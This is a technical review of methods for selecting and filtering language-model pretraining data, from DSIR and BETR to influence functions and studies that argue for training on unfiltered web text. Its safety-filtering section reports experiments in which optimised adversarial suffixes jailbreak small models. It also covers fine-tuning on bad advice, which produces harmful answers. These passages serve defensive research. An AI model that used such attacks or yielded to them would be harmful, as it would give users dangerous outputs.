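Counting is fast enough that DSIR selected 100 million documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, in 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine. But the sum grows with document length. If every item is 1% more common in the target than in the pool, a document with 200 items gets a weight of about 7 and one with 400 items gets about 54. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) also notes this length bias and reduces it by averaging over the items instead of summing.

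Xie and colleagues tested DSIR on small models that fill in missing words, giving every method the same training compute. On GLUE, a set of language understanding tests, DSIR reached 82.3%, random selection 80.3%, and GPT-3's classifier method 79.9%. GPT-3's method adds random noise to the selection threshold to keep some variety. Without the noise, the same classifier reached 81.5%, so the noise accounts for most of DSIR's lead over GPT-3's method. When they trained an existing model further for eight specialised tasks, DSIR scored 83.8 and the noise-free classifier 83.7.

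The formula also leaves the choice of target open. Xie and colleagues call their use of Wikipedia and books "just a heuristic". Across the eight specialised tasks, selecting data for the worst of the eight targets instead of the right one lowered scores by 6% on average. In a later comparison on eight benchmarks, *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto, 2024) found that DSIR had a worse average rank than random selection. In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiment, imitating a reference set lowered the loss on the reference text but gave worse benchmark results than using a classifier. A rule can therefore achieve its stated objective and still produce a worse model if the objective is a poor stand-in for what the developer wanted.

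### Ranking by similarity to benchmark questions

If benchmark scores are what the developer wants, the benchmarks themselves can serve as the target. Apple researchers tried this in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, with a rule they named BETR, for benchmark-targeted ranking. They used a neural text encoder to turn about 14,000 benchmark questions and 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists. Each question $i$ then ranks all the documents by similarity, giving document $j$ the rank $r_{ij}$, and the document's score depends on its best rank from any question:

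$$S_j=\max_i v(r_{ij}),\qquad v \text{ decreasing}.$$

The 10 million documents are less than 0.1% of the pool. To cover the rest, the researchers trained a fastText classifier to recognise the top tenth of the sample, ran it on the whole pool and kept the top 10% of tokens.

This derivation is weaker than DSIR's because it doesn't prove that text resembling a question helps a model answer it, and the researchers settled the details by ablation. Rewarding documents for their average closeness to many questions gave a score of 58.2 over ten benchmarks, compared with 62.2 for rewarding only the closest match. The researchers also replaced fastText with a small language model that predicted the top tenth more accurately (82.4% against 75.4%), but the resulting training data was no better.

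They trained more than 500 models in total and expressed the gains as compute multipliers. A multiplier of 2 means that the other method needs twice the training compute to reach the same score. BETR's multiplier over Li and colleagues' classifier was 1.8 on one pool of web text and 2.5 on another. The multipliers exclude the compute used for scoring, but that should be small because the compute-intensive encoder processes so little of the pool.

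Leaked test answers do not explain BETR's benchmark scores. The researchers used only the benchmarks' training questions where these existed, and switching to the test questions changed the average score by 0.1 points. Removing web pages that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average score by 0.2 points. But BETR may still teach to the test by narrowing what the model learns. To check this, the researchers built a second set of 39 benchmarks that did not overlap with the first ten, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens.

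| Selection from the first pool | Score on the 10 benchmarks | Score on the 39 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the 10 | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

BETR leads by 1.7 points on the benchmarks it targets and trails by 2.1 on the others. Targeting a single benchmark is worse still. In shorter runs of 140 billion tokens, a model of the same size scored 26.2% on MMLU, barely better than chance, when its data targeted only LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. When the data targeted all ten benchmarks, the same kind of model scored 48.9%.

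BETR is best judged by its scores on benchmarks that played no part in the selection. When it targeted the 39 benchmarks, it beat the classifier on the other ten by 0.2 points, and by 0.7 on the second pool. So most of its advantage comes from selecting data to match the benchmarks it is scored on. This is still a decent result, because BETR matched a tuned classifier without anyone having to try out reference sets by hand. Li and colleagues also relied on benchmarks when they chose the classifier's reference set, since they tried several and kept the one with the best scores. BETR is easier to criticise because it fits the selection to benchmarks openly, while they did so by trial and error.

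### Learning from models that already exist

Many organisations have already trained models on different data, and comparing those models may reveal which text matters. Thrush and colleagues took 90 public models and measured each one's loss on 25 pages from each of 9,841 websites. They then looked for sites on which the models with lower loss also made fewer benchmark errors. If model $k$ has benchmark error $y_k$ and loss $x_{k,j}$ on site $j$, the site's score is

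$$\gamma_j=\sum_{k\neq l}\operatorname{sign}(y_k-y_l)\,\bigl(\operatorname{rank}_j(x_{k,j})-\operatorname{rank}_j(x_{l,j})\bigr).$$

Suppose three models have error rates of 30%, 40% and 50%. A site on which their losses are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 scores 8, because the losses are in the same order as the errors. A site on which their losses are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9 scores −4. The method takes sites in descending order of score, using all of each site's text once, until it has enough tokens. A fastText classifier then learns to distinguish the chosen sites from the rejected ones, so it can filter individual pages.

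The argument for training on these sites starts from a model of benchmark error,

$$y=f\Bigl(\sum_j\theta_j x_j+\varepsilon\Bigr),$$

where $f$ is some unknown increasing function, $\varepsilon$ is noise and $\theta_j$ is the importance of site $j$. If no $\theta_j$ is negative, a developer can rescale them to add up to 1 and use them as the share of training data to take from each site. The training loss is then $\sum_j\theta_j x_j$, the same quantity that determines the error, so the model with the lowest training loss also has the lowest expected error. The developer doesn't need to know $f$. Thrush and colleagues also proved that, with ranks rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected contribution of each pair of models to a site's score is

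$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\theta_j}{2\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This rises with $\theta_j$, so sorting sites by score should sort them by importance.

The proof assumes that losses on different sites vary independently and follow a normal distribution. Real losses don't, because a few common factors, such as a site's language and how predictable its text is, account for most of the variation. A correlation between a site's loss and benchmark scores also doesn't show that training on the site improves those scores. Larger models tend to have lower losses and better benchmark scores, so a site could score well because its loss tracks model size closely, even if training on it would help little. The top ten sites for a school science benchmark include several opticians, two children's hospitals and an animal hospital. It's hard to tell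 from this list whether the method has found clear explanatory writing or an accident of the sample.

In their initial ablations, Thrush and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on 3.2 billion tokens and ranked seven selection methods on eight benchmarks. Their own method had an average rank of 1.75. Li and colleagues' classifier averaged 3.75 with its standard English filter, but this was hardly a fair test because four of the benchmarks were in other languages. With a filter for the right language, it averaged 1.375 and narrowly won.

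They then published a plan for larger experiments before running them, which prevented them from reporting only the favourable ones. These experiments used models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens for each method, and averaged results over 22 benchmarks. Their method beat the classifier when selecting from raw web text, and its lead grew with model size. It gave no benefit when selecting from text that Li and colleagues had already cleaned. I put more weight on the second comparison, because Li and colleagues designed their classifier as the last step of a pipeline and most developers clean their text first. Scoring took little compute because it only required running 90 models, which other people had already trained, on a small sample.

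The method depends on several choices that the theory does not determine, including which benchmarks to use, whether to select whole websites, and where to set the cutoff between chosen and rejected sites. It may also work less well for developers with unusual data, since it predicted benchmark performance less accurately for models trained on atypical data, such as text written by other models.

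### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the loss on a target would change if the developer removed one training example and trained again. It does so without the retraining. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss $J(\theta)$ over $n$ training examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $J(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$. At the new minimum the slope is zero in every direction:

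$$\nabla J(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

Here the gradient $\nabla$ lists how fast a loss changes with each parameter. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell(z)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z).$$

The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of $J$ and describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$. Multiplying the resulting change in parameters by the gradient of the target loss gives the influence formula:

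$$\Delta L_{\text{target}}\approx\frac1n\,\nabla L_{\text{target}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z).$$

A positive value means that removing $z$ would raise the target loss, so the developer should keep it. A negative value means that removing $z$ would lower the loss.

A model with one parameter, $\theta$, shows where the formula is right and where it is wrong. Fitting $\theta$ to the numbers 0, 2 and 10 by minimising the average of $(\theta-z)^2/2$ gives their mean, 4. The target is 1, and the target loss is $(\theta-1)^2/2$, which is 4.5 at $\theta=4$. The gradient of the target loss is $4-1=3$, the gradient for the number 10 is $4-10=-6$, and $H=1$. The formula therefore predicts that removing 10 changes the target loss by $\frac13\times3\times(-6)=-6$.

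| Removed | New mean | New target loss | True change | Change from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | −4.5 | −6 |
| 0 | 6 | 12.5 | +8 | +4 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | +3.5 | +2 |
| 0 and 2 | 10 | 40.5 | +36 | +6 |

The formula ranks the three numbers correctly, so a developer who wanted to remove one of them would remove the right one. But the predicted sizes are wrong, and the predicted fall of 6 is impossible because the loss was only 4.5 to begin with. The formula treats removal as a very small change, but here it takes away a third of the data. With a thousand copies of each number, the prediction for removing a single 10 would be almost exact, at −0.006, but the prediction for removing all thousand 10s would again be −6, when the true change is −4.5. A pretraining filter discards a large part of the pool, so it resembles the second case however much data there is.

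The effect of removing several items also isn't the sum of their individual effects. Removing 0 alone adds 8 to the target loss and removing 2 alone adds 3.5, but removing both adds 36 rather than 11.5, because each number keeps the mean low when the other is missing. In a text collection, two pages that explain the same fact may each look dispensable for this reason, and a filter that scores pages separately could delete both.

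For a language model with a billion parameters, $H$ has a billion billion entries, which is too many to compute exactly, let alone invert. Developers also stop training long before the loss reaches a minimum, so the first step of the derivation does not hold. *ZOIF* (2026) therefore treats the score of an unfinished model as a local proxy, which has its usual meaning only where the gradient of the training loss is zero. Computing a separate gradient for every document also takes a lot of compute. One shortcut is to compute influence for a sample of documents and train a small model to predict it for the others. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) warns that the small model's limited capacity makes the predictions less accurate, and that relying too heavily on influence can reduce the variety of the data.

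### Datamodels

A datamodel estimates each document's contribution to the target loss from experiments instead of calculus. The developer trains many models on random subsets of the pool, records each model's target loss, and fits a regression that predicts this loss based on which documents were in the subset. Engstrom and colleagues' additive rule, which picks the documents with the smallest contributions, uses such estimates.

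The method doesn't assume a tiny nudge, but it still assumes that contributions add up. In the example above, the three subsets of two numbers have target losses of 0, 8 and 12.5. A sum fits these exactly if 0 contributes −2.25, 2 contributes 2.25 and 10 contributes 10.25. But for the subset containing only 10, the sum gives 10.25, while the true loss is 40.5. Because a datamodel fitted to subsets of one size can be badly wrong about another, the developer should fit it to subsets about as large as the final training set.

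Thrush and colleagues estimate that this training can cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for a hard benchmark such as MMLU, because smaller models often do no better than chance and their scores provide no useful signal for the regression. The developer also chooses the target loss and the cheaper test model used in place of the real one.

The evidence that selection rules derived from an objective beat a tuned classifier is weak. Engstrom and colleagues compared their selection with DSIR and with GPT-3's noisy classifier, which Xie and colleagues had found easy to beat. Li and colleagues later tested selection methods that require more compute, and none beat their fastText classifier.

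### Estimating usefulness during training

Influence functions and datamodels give each document one fixed score, but a document's usefulness probably changes as the model learns. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples with the most influence in the past are not necessarily the best ones to show a model next. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the data again at every training step, aiming for the largest fall in loss on a target set after that one step.

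Let $u_z$ be the change in direction that document $z$ would cause, after the optimiser (the program that turns gradients into parameter updates) has rescaled its gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target loss, $\eta$ the step size and $G$ the sum of $u$ over the documents already chosen for this step. The score is

$$U_z=\eta\,u_z^{\top}g-\eta^2\,u_z^{\top}G.$$

The first term raises the score of documents that push the model towards a lower target loss. The second lowers the score of documents that push the model in the same direction as those already chosen, so a second copy of a page scores lower than the first. Because the rule covers only one step ahead, it does not require the model to be at a minimum or $H$ to be invertible.

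The second term still relies on a heuristic. The exact expression is $\eta^2u_z^{\top}HG$, with $H$ now the Hessian of the target loss, but Wang and colleagues replace $H$ with the identity matrix. This assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction, which is true in the three-number example, where $H$ is 1, but there is little reason to expect it of a language model. They also score only 512 tokens of each sequence and estimate $g$ from eight target sequences at a time. To limit the effect of noise, they draw documents at random with probability proportional to $e^{U_z/\tau}$, where a larger $\tau$ makes the choice more random.

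Wang and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. Their method beat random selection by an average of 2.2 percentage points across ten benchmarks, and for the largest model it matched random selection's performance with an eighth of the compute. They report that the method also beat static classifier filters and earlier methods that select data during training. They equalised the number of tokens used for updates but did not count the compute used for scoring. They put that compute at 4.7%, far too little to explain an eightfold reduction.

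I'm more worried about the target, which was built from the web documents most similar to benchmark validation questions, so the objection to BETR applies here too. A fair comparison would be with a classifier aimed at the same questions. A rule that measures benefit only one step ahead could also undervalue text that helps only later, such as the basics of a subject that the target questions build on.

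### Guarantees about labels

A proof can also concern the labels a filter relies on, instead of the model trained on the filtered data. Like FineWeb-Edu, *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep the documents that a large language model would rate as good, without having the model read them all. It groups similar documents on the branches of a tree. Starting with the whole tree, it has the language model rate $N$ random documents from a branch. If nearly all are good, it keeps the whole branch. If nearly all are bad, it discards the branch. Otherwise, it splits the branch and repeats the process on each part.

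Let the rule keep a branch when at least a share $1-\beta$ of its sample is good, and let $K$ be the number of branches at the end. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of good documents among those kept is at least

$$1-\beta-\sqrt{\frac{\log(1.3K/\delta)}{N}},$$

after at most $2KN$ ratings. With 1,000 final branches, $\beta=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 ratings per branch, the guarantee is that 80% of the kept documents are good, for no more than two million ratings. With 100 ratings per branch it falls to 58%.

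The reduction in ratings depends on the assumption that a fairly small number of branches are almost purely good or purely bad. If good and bad pages are mixed together everywhere, the method keeps splitting until it has rated a large part of the pool. The guarantee covers only agreement with the language model's ratings, and the question put to that model came from FineWeb-Edu, so the derivation yields only an efficient way to apply a heuristic. In training runs of 172 billion tokens, with models of up to 4 billion parameters, the method beat random selection on average over eight benchmarks. It also beat FineWeb-Edu's filter, but Busa-Fekete and colleagues call that comparison inconclusive because the two methods got their ratings from different language models.

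### Influence as a safety filter

Influence has a natural use in safety filtering. If $L$ is the retain loss minus $\lambda$ times the forget loss, the influence formula becomes

$$\Delta L\approx\frac1n\,\bigl(\nabla L_{\text{retain}}-\lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}\bigr)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z).$$

If removing a page would raise the forget loss by 3 units and the retain loss by 1, the filter should remove it when $\lambda$ is above one third. A classifier that recognises dangerous subjects cannot apply this rule because it does not estimate either effect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests filtering by influence for a similar reason, since its classifier is trained on a proxy for the content that the filter should remove. The formula does not set $\lambda$, so somebody has to decide how much useful knowledge to give up.

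Several groups tried influence-based removal in 2026, but on fine-tuning data. Training on harmless-looking fine-tuning examples can make a model easier to talk into harmful answers. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public dataset for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, by how closely each example's gradient matched the gradients of known unsafe answers. They removed the highest-scoring 20% and trained three small models on the rest.

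They then attacked the models by adding an optimised string of characters to harmful requests. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. For the middle column, a language model read the examples and removed the 20% it rated least safe.

| Model | All data | Language model removes 20% | Gradients remove 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
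| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient filter helped in all three cases, and the models' scores on general, coding, mathematics and medical tests mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. Having a language model read the examples for harmful content hardly helped. The two filters also differed in what they removed. The language model removed 15.4 to 15.6% of each of three sets of mathematics problems, while the gradient filter removed 7.9%, 19.4% and 17.2%. The gradient filter tended to remove worked solutions with program errors and arithmetic told as a story. Reddy and colleagues do not claim that these features cause the harm, and they tried only one set of unsafe answers as the target.

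To reduce the computation, they left $H^{-1}$ out of the formula and used gradients from only the last four blocks of the network. They argue that exact influence values are unnecessary because a filter needs only a ranking. But omitting $H^{-1}$ can change the ranking too. Suppose the loss curves a hundred times more sharply in the first direction than in the second, and the target gradient is $(1,1)$. Without $H^{-1}$, an example with gradient $(2,0)$ ranks above one with gradient $(0,1)$, by 2 to 1, but with $H^{-1}$ it ranks below, by 0.02 to 1.

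Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give some evidence that this doesn't matter much in practice. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which led it to give harmful answers to 45% of unrelated test questions. Then they tried several ways of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove, and trained the model again 12 times for each. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth changed little. Using an approximation of $H$ worked only slightly better than using plain gradient similarity.

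They also compared influence with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. Removing the fifth of examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. That test put WildGuard at a disadvantage, since all the examples were bad advice. In an even mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad examples almost perfectly, but filtering by influence still worked at least as well. *Concept Influence* (2026), which also filtered fine-tuning data for misaligned behaviour, found that approximations requiring about a tenth of the computation gave results comparable to full influence calculations.

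*Bergson* (2026) comes closer to the aim of removing dangerous knowledge. Its experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had already filtered the pretraining data for biological hazards. The researchers trained the model further on 130 million tokens, mostly text related to such hazards, and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's score on a biosecurity test. Removing the most influential 10% of tokens and training again raised the loss on the test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. This is good evidence that the estimates found the right tokens, but random removal is a weak baseline that a classifier would also have beaten.

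None of these experiments pretrained a model from scratch, and two problems could arise at that scale. The first is the amount of compute needed for scoring. Reddy and colleagues scored their examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. At that speed, scoring the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo 3 pool would take about 84,000 processor-hours if the documents were similar in length to those examples. That is slightly more than Penedo and colleagues used for all their FineWeb ablations. A large developer could afford this much compute, and could use less by scoring a sample and training a classifier on the results.

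The other problem is that a developer has to filter the data before training the model, so the scores must come from a smaller or older one. Reddy and colleagues computed their scores with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the scores worked for Llama and Olmo. But Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores carried over only partly to other models and worked best on the model that had produced them. Whether influence scores are worth the extra compute over a classifier could depend on how much accuracy they lose when applied to a different model.

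## How much to remove for a given amount of computing power

Once developers have ranked the documents, they still have to decide where to cut the list. A stricter threshold raises the average usefulness of the text but leaves less of it. If the computing budget allows training on more tokens than the filter leaves, the developers have to repeat some of the text, and a model learns less from a page each time it sees it. The best threshold therefore depends on the budget, and a filter that works best for small test models may be too strict for a large one.

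The strictest public filters already run into this limit. DCLM-Baseline, which Li and colleagues made with their fastText classifier, has about 3.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb for using training compute efficiently is 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, or more than five passes through the dataset.

### What repeated text is worth

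In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly repeated text loses its value. They trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters on parts of C4, some for as many as 1,500 passes. For the first few repetitions, repeated text was almost as useful as new text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once.

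They summarised the results in a formula. If a dataset has $U$ tokens and the model sees them $R$ more times after the first pass, the training is worth as much as one pass over

$$D'=U+U\,R^*\bigl(1-e^{-R/R^*}\bigr)$$

fresh tokens, where the experiments put $R^*$ at about 15.

| Passes over the same text | Equivalent passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
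| 40 | 14.9 |
| unlimited | 16 |

Suppose a filter keeps the best tenth of a pool. A developer with enough compute for one pass over the whole pool could instead make ten passes over the best tenth. By the formula, this reduces the effective data by 22%, a loss that better text could easily make up for. With ten times the compute, the choice is between ten passes over the whole pool and a hundred over the best tenth, and filtering reduces the effective data by almost 80%.

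The formula comes from a single dataset and cannot describe a model that gets worse with more training, which happened in some of the longer runs, such as those with 44 passes over the data. But it gives a reasonable first estimate of the downside of a strict threshold.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested two filters on 4.2-billion-parameter models trained on 84 billion tokens, including repeats. Keeping the quarter of documents that a Wikipedia-trained model predicted best, and repeating them almost twice, improved results on 19 tasks, but deleting all overlapping passages and repeating the rest four times did not. They advised developers who are short of text to filter only noisy datasets and to add program code, which could make up half the training data without lowering scores on language tasks.

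### Matching the threshold to the budget

The first direct evidence that the best threshold depends on compute came from models that match images to captions. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps the 10% whose captions fit their images best. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy over 18 tasks by 7.5%. After about 450 million examples, training on the unfiltered pool gave higher accuracy. By then the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times.

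With milder thresholds too, keeping the top 10–20% worked best for the smallest budget and keeping the top 40% worked worst, and the order reversed for the largest budget. Goyal and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each quality band, with a half-life for how quickly its examples lose value, and used the curves to predict the best combination of bands for a given budget without training on the combinations. Their numbers do not apply to language models, because image-caption training compares examples with each other, so doubling the pool quadruples the number of comparisons.

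For language models, *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) supports strict filtering. It compares a version of RefinedWeb with DCLM-Baseline, a stricter dataset made from the top 10% of it. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat one pass over the looser dataset, but only with a higher weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The table shows the results for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens, counting repeats, and scored on the 22 tasks from *DataComp-LM*.

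| Passes over DCLM-Baseline | Normal weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With ten passes over the data, doubling the weight decay recovers more than half of the performance lost to repetition. An ablation that keeps the training settings fixed would therefore make a strict filter look worse than it is. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay roughly with the square root of the number of passes.

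They also tried giving each document its own number of copies. From a 280-billion-token pool with many duplicates, they built 138-billion-token training sets for 7-billion-parameter models. The model trained on up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of the others scored 41.2. The model trained on about three copies of each selected document scored 40.4, and the one trained with the duplicates left as they were scored 34.1. The difference between the top two scores is small enough to be chance, but the drop to 34.1 is too large for that.

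Goyal's and Fang's results are compatible. Fang and colleagues compared ten passes over a tenth of the data with one pass over all of it, and the formula gives a 22% penalty for that much repetition. They expected the result to reverse when text is much scarcer than compute, with RefinedWeb repeated a couple of times beating DCLM-Baseline repeated heavily, but they did not test this.

### Training on the unfiltered web

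In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University did test it, and went further by dropping the filter altogether. They value a dataset $D$ by the lowest loss that any model trained on it can reach,

$$\mathcal{L}^*(D)=\min_{M,N}\;\ell\bigl(\mathcal{A}(D,M,N)\bigr),$$

where $M$ is the number of parameters, $N$ is the length of training, $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure and $\ell$ is the loss on test text. Compute does not appear in this definition. In practice, they trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters for longer and longer, tuning the weight decay, until the gains levelled off or they ran out of compute.

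The experiments could not cover all of Common Crawl, so they used random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token archive of pages from before 2023. On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions. Three versions each used a single rule from the usual pipelines, and the other two used the complete RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline recipes.

| Filter | Share of the pool it keeps | Tokens left from 670 million |
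|---|---|---|
| Stop words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

The unfiltered pool gave the worst loss of the six datasets with little compute and the best with enough compute. Both model size and training length mattered. The 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered pool than on the four larger filtered sets, even after 100 billion tokens. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered pool overtook all five filtered sets, and it did so earlier in training as the models grew. The best loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool.

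This is more surprising because the test text was clean. Mohri and colleagues averaged the loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and text written by a language model. A model trained on everything, including foreign-language pages and spam, became better at predicting filtered English than one trained only on filtered English.

With a large enough model and enough training, the raw pool still beat DCLM-Baseline when DCLM-Baseline was expanded from 14 million tokens to 100 million, more than the RefinedWeb version had. This answers the objection that DCLM-Baseline lost only because 14 million tokens is too few for any large model. Having so few tokens is also realistic, since this filter keeps about one fiftieth of the text however big the pool is.

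A second objection is that Mohri and colleagues mostly measured loss. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a filter that does worse on loss might still do better on benchmarks, as some of Nait Saada and colleagues' filters did. On three easy benchmarks, Mohri and colleagues saw roughly the same trends as for loss, with much more noise. The question remains open for harder tasks such as MMLU, on which models this small mostly guess.

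### Adding junk on purpose

To find out how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds to the 670-million-token pool. For the first, they invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random. For the second, they took real web pages from outside the pool and shuffled the words.

Adding random strings or shuffled pages hurt the 15-million-parameter model, but the damage shrank as models grew. Larger models came close to matching the plain pool when trained with random strings, and did better still with shuffled pages. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter models trained with shuffled pages had a lower loss than the one trained on the pool alone. The exception was the model trained on eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, which was still improving when training stopped at 100 billion tokens.

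A shuffled page still keeps the same words together, so a model trained on a page containing "France" and "Paris" can learn that they are connected. The experiment shows that training on a badly damaged new page can help a large model more than training again on an intact old one. It does not show that shuffling is harmless, because the shuffled pages were also new.

The model trained with twice as much shuffled text as normal text lost its advantage on the first token of a document, because it needs a few words to distinguish a shuffled page from a normal one. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, also found that random noise raised the loss by much less than its share of the data. They warn that the noise may still hurt performance on later tasks, which loss does not fully predict.

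### From a small sample to all of Common Crawl

A result on only 670 million tokens might not hold for larger pools, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on larger ones. For each pool, they looked for the crossing point, which is the least training on the raw pool that beats the best result a model of the same size can get from RefinedWeb with any amount of training. The table gives approximate crossing points for a 1-billion-parameter model, with compute estimated at the standard six operations per parameter per token.

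| Raw pool | Passes needed | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion | $4\times10^{18}$ |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion | $4\times10^{19}$ |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion | $6\times10^{20}$ |

A pool 15 times larger needs about 150 times the compute to reach the crossing point. A model that is too small never reaches it. An 80-million-parameter model did on the smallest pool but not on the largest. Larger models need fewer passes over the data to get there, so a developer who wants to use a larger raw pool also has to use a larger model.

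To project this to the full 240 trillion tokens, they needed a rule for how model size and training length grow together. They tried two rules, 600 training tokens per parameter and four passes over the pool. Both gave about $10^{30}$ operations as the point where unfiltered data beats RefinedWeb, but for very different models. At 600 tokens per parameter, $10^{30}$ operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for some 42 passes. With four passes, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters.

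The fits are close, with $R^2$ above 0.99, but each uses at most five model sizes, and some of the crossing points are themselves extrapolated. The full archive is 24,000 times larger than the largest pool tested. The projection could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

No developer is known to have come close to using that much compute. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the highest estimate for any model is about $9.4\times10^{26}$ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The projected crossing point is more than 1,000 times higher. These estimates include fine-tuning as well as pretraining, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, and many of the newest leading models have no estimate. Some strong models use much less compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly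 used no more than $10^{26}$ operations.

The largest training runs would reach $10^{30}$ operations in about 2031 if they kept growing 4.3-fold a year, the rate Our World in Data gives for notable models since 2010. They would get there a few months earlier at the fivefold yearly rate that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, gives for frontier language models since 2020. Both dates require four or five more years of such growth, which is a strong assumption.

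Strict filters become a problem much sooner. If a developer spent $9.4\times10^{26}$ operations entirely on pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, the model would process about 56 trillion tokens. That would take 15 passes over DCLM-Baseline but fewer than two over the 31 trillion tokens that RefinedWeb's filters would leave from the full archive. At 600 tokens per parameter, it would take about 80 and 10 passes, respectively. So for the largest current runs, DCLM-Baseline's filter is probably too strict to supply most of the text, while RefinedWeb's level of filtering still looks sensible. Developers can also use code, books and model-written text, so they have less need to repeat web pages.

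### Why a large model can absorb junk

Mohri and colleagues explain the role of model size with a simple mathematical model. The task is to predict output numbers from input numbers using a matrix of rank $r$, where the rank is the number of independent patterns the matrix can hold. Each kind of document is a separate task with its own inputs, so a model can always tell which task it faces. Let $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ be the strengths of the patterns (technically, singular values). They proved that the lowest achievable loss, beyond unavoidable noise, is

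$$\sum_{j>r}\sigma_j^2,$$

the sum of the squared strengths of the patterns that do not fit.

Take a useful task of strength 1 and a junk task of strength 3, which also have separate outputs. A squared strength is the task's frequency multiplied by the size of its signal, so these numbers could describe equally strong signals with junk nine times as common. That is close to the 87% of the pool that RefinedWeb removes. The ideal matrix is

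$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},$$

and the extra loss of a model is the sum of the squared differences between its entries and those of $A$. A rank-1 model has room for one pattern. If it learns the useful task, it misses the 3 and its loss is 9. If it learns the junk, it misses the 1 and its loss is 1. Training minimises the loss, so the model learns the junk.

| Model | Training data | What it learns | Loss on the useful task |
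|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | everything | junk | 1 |
| Rank 1 | useful only | useful task | 0 |
| Rank 2 | everything | both | 0 |
| Rank 2 | useful only | useful task | 0 |

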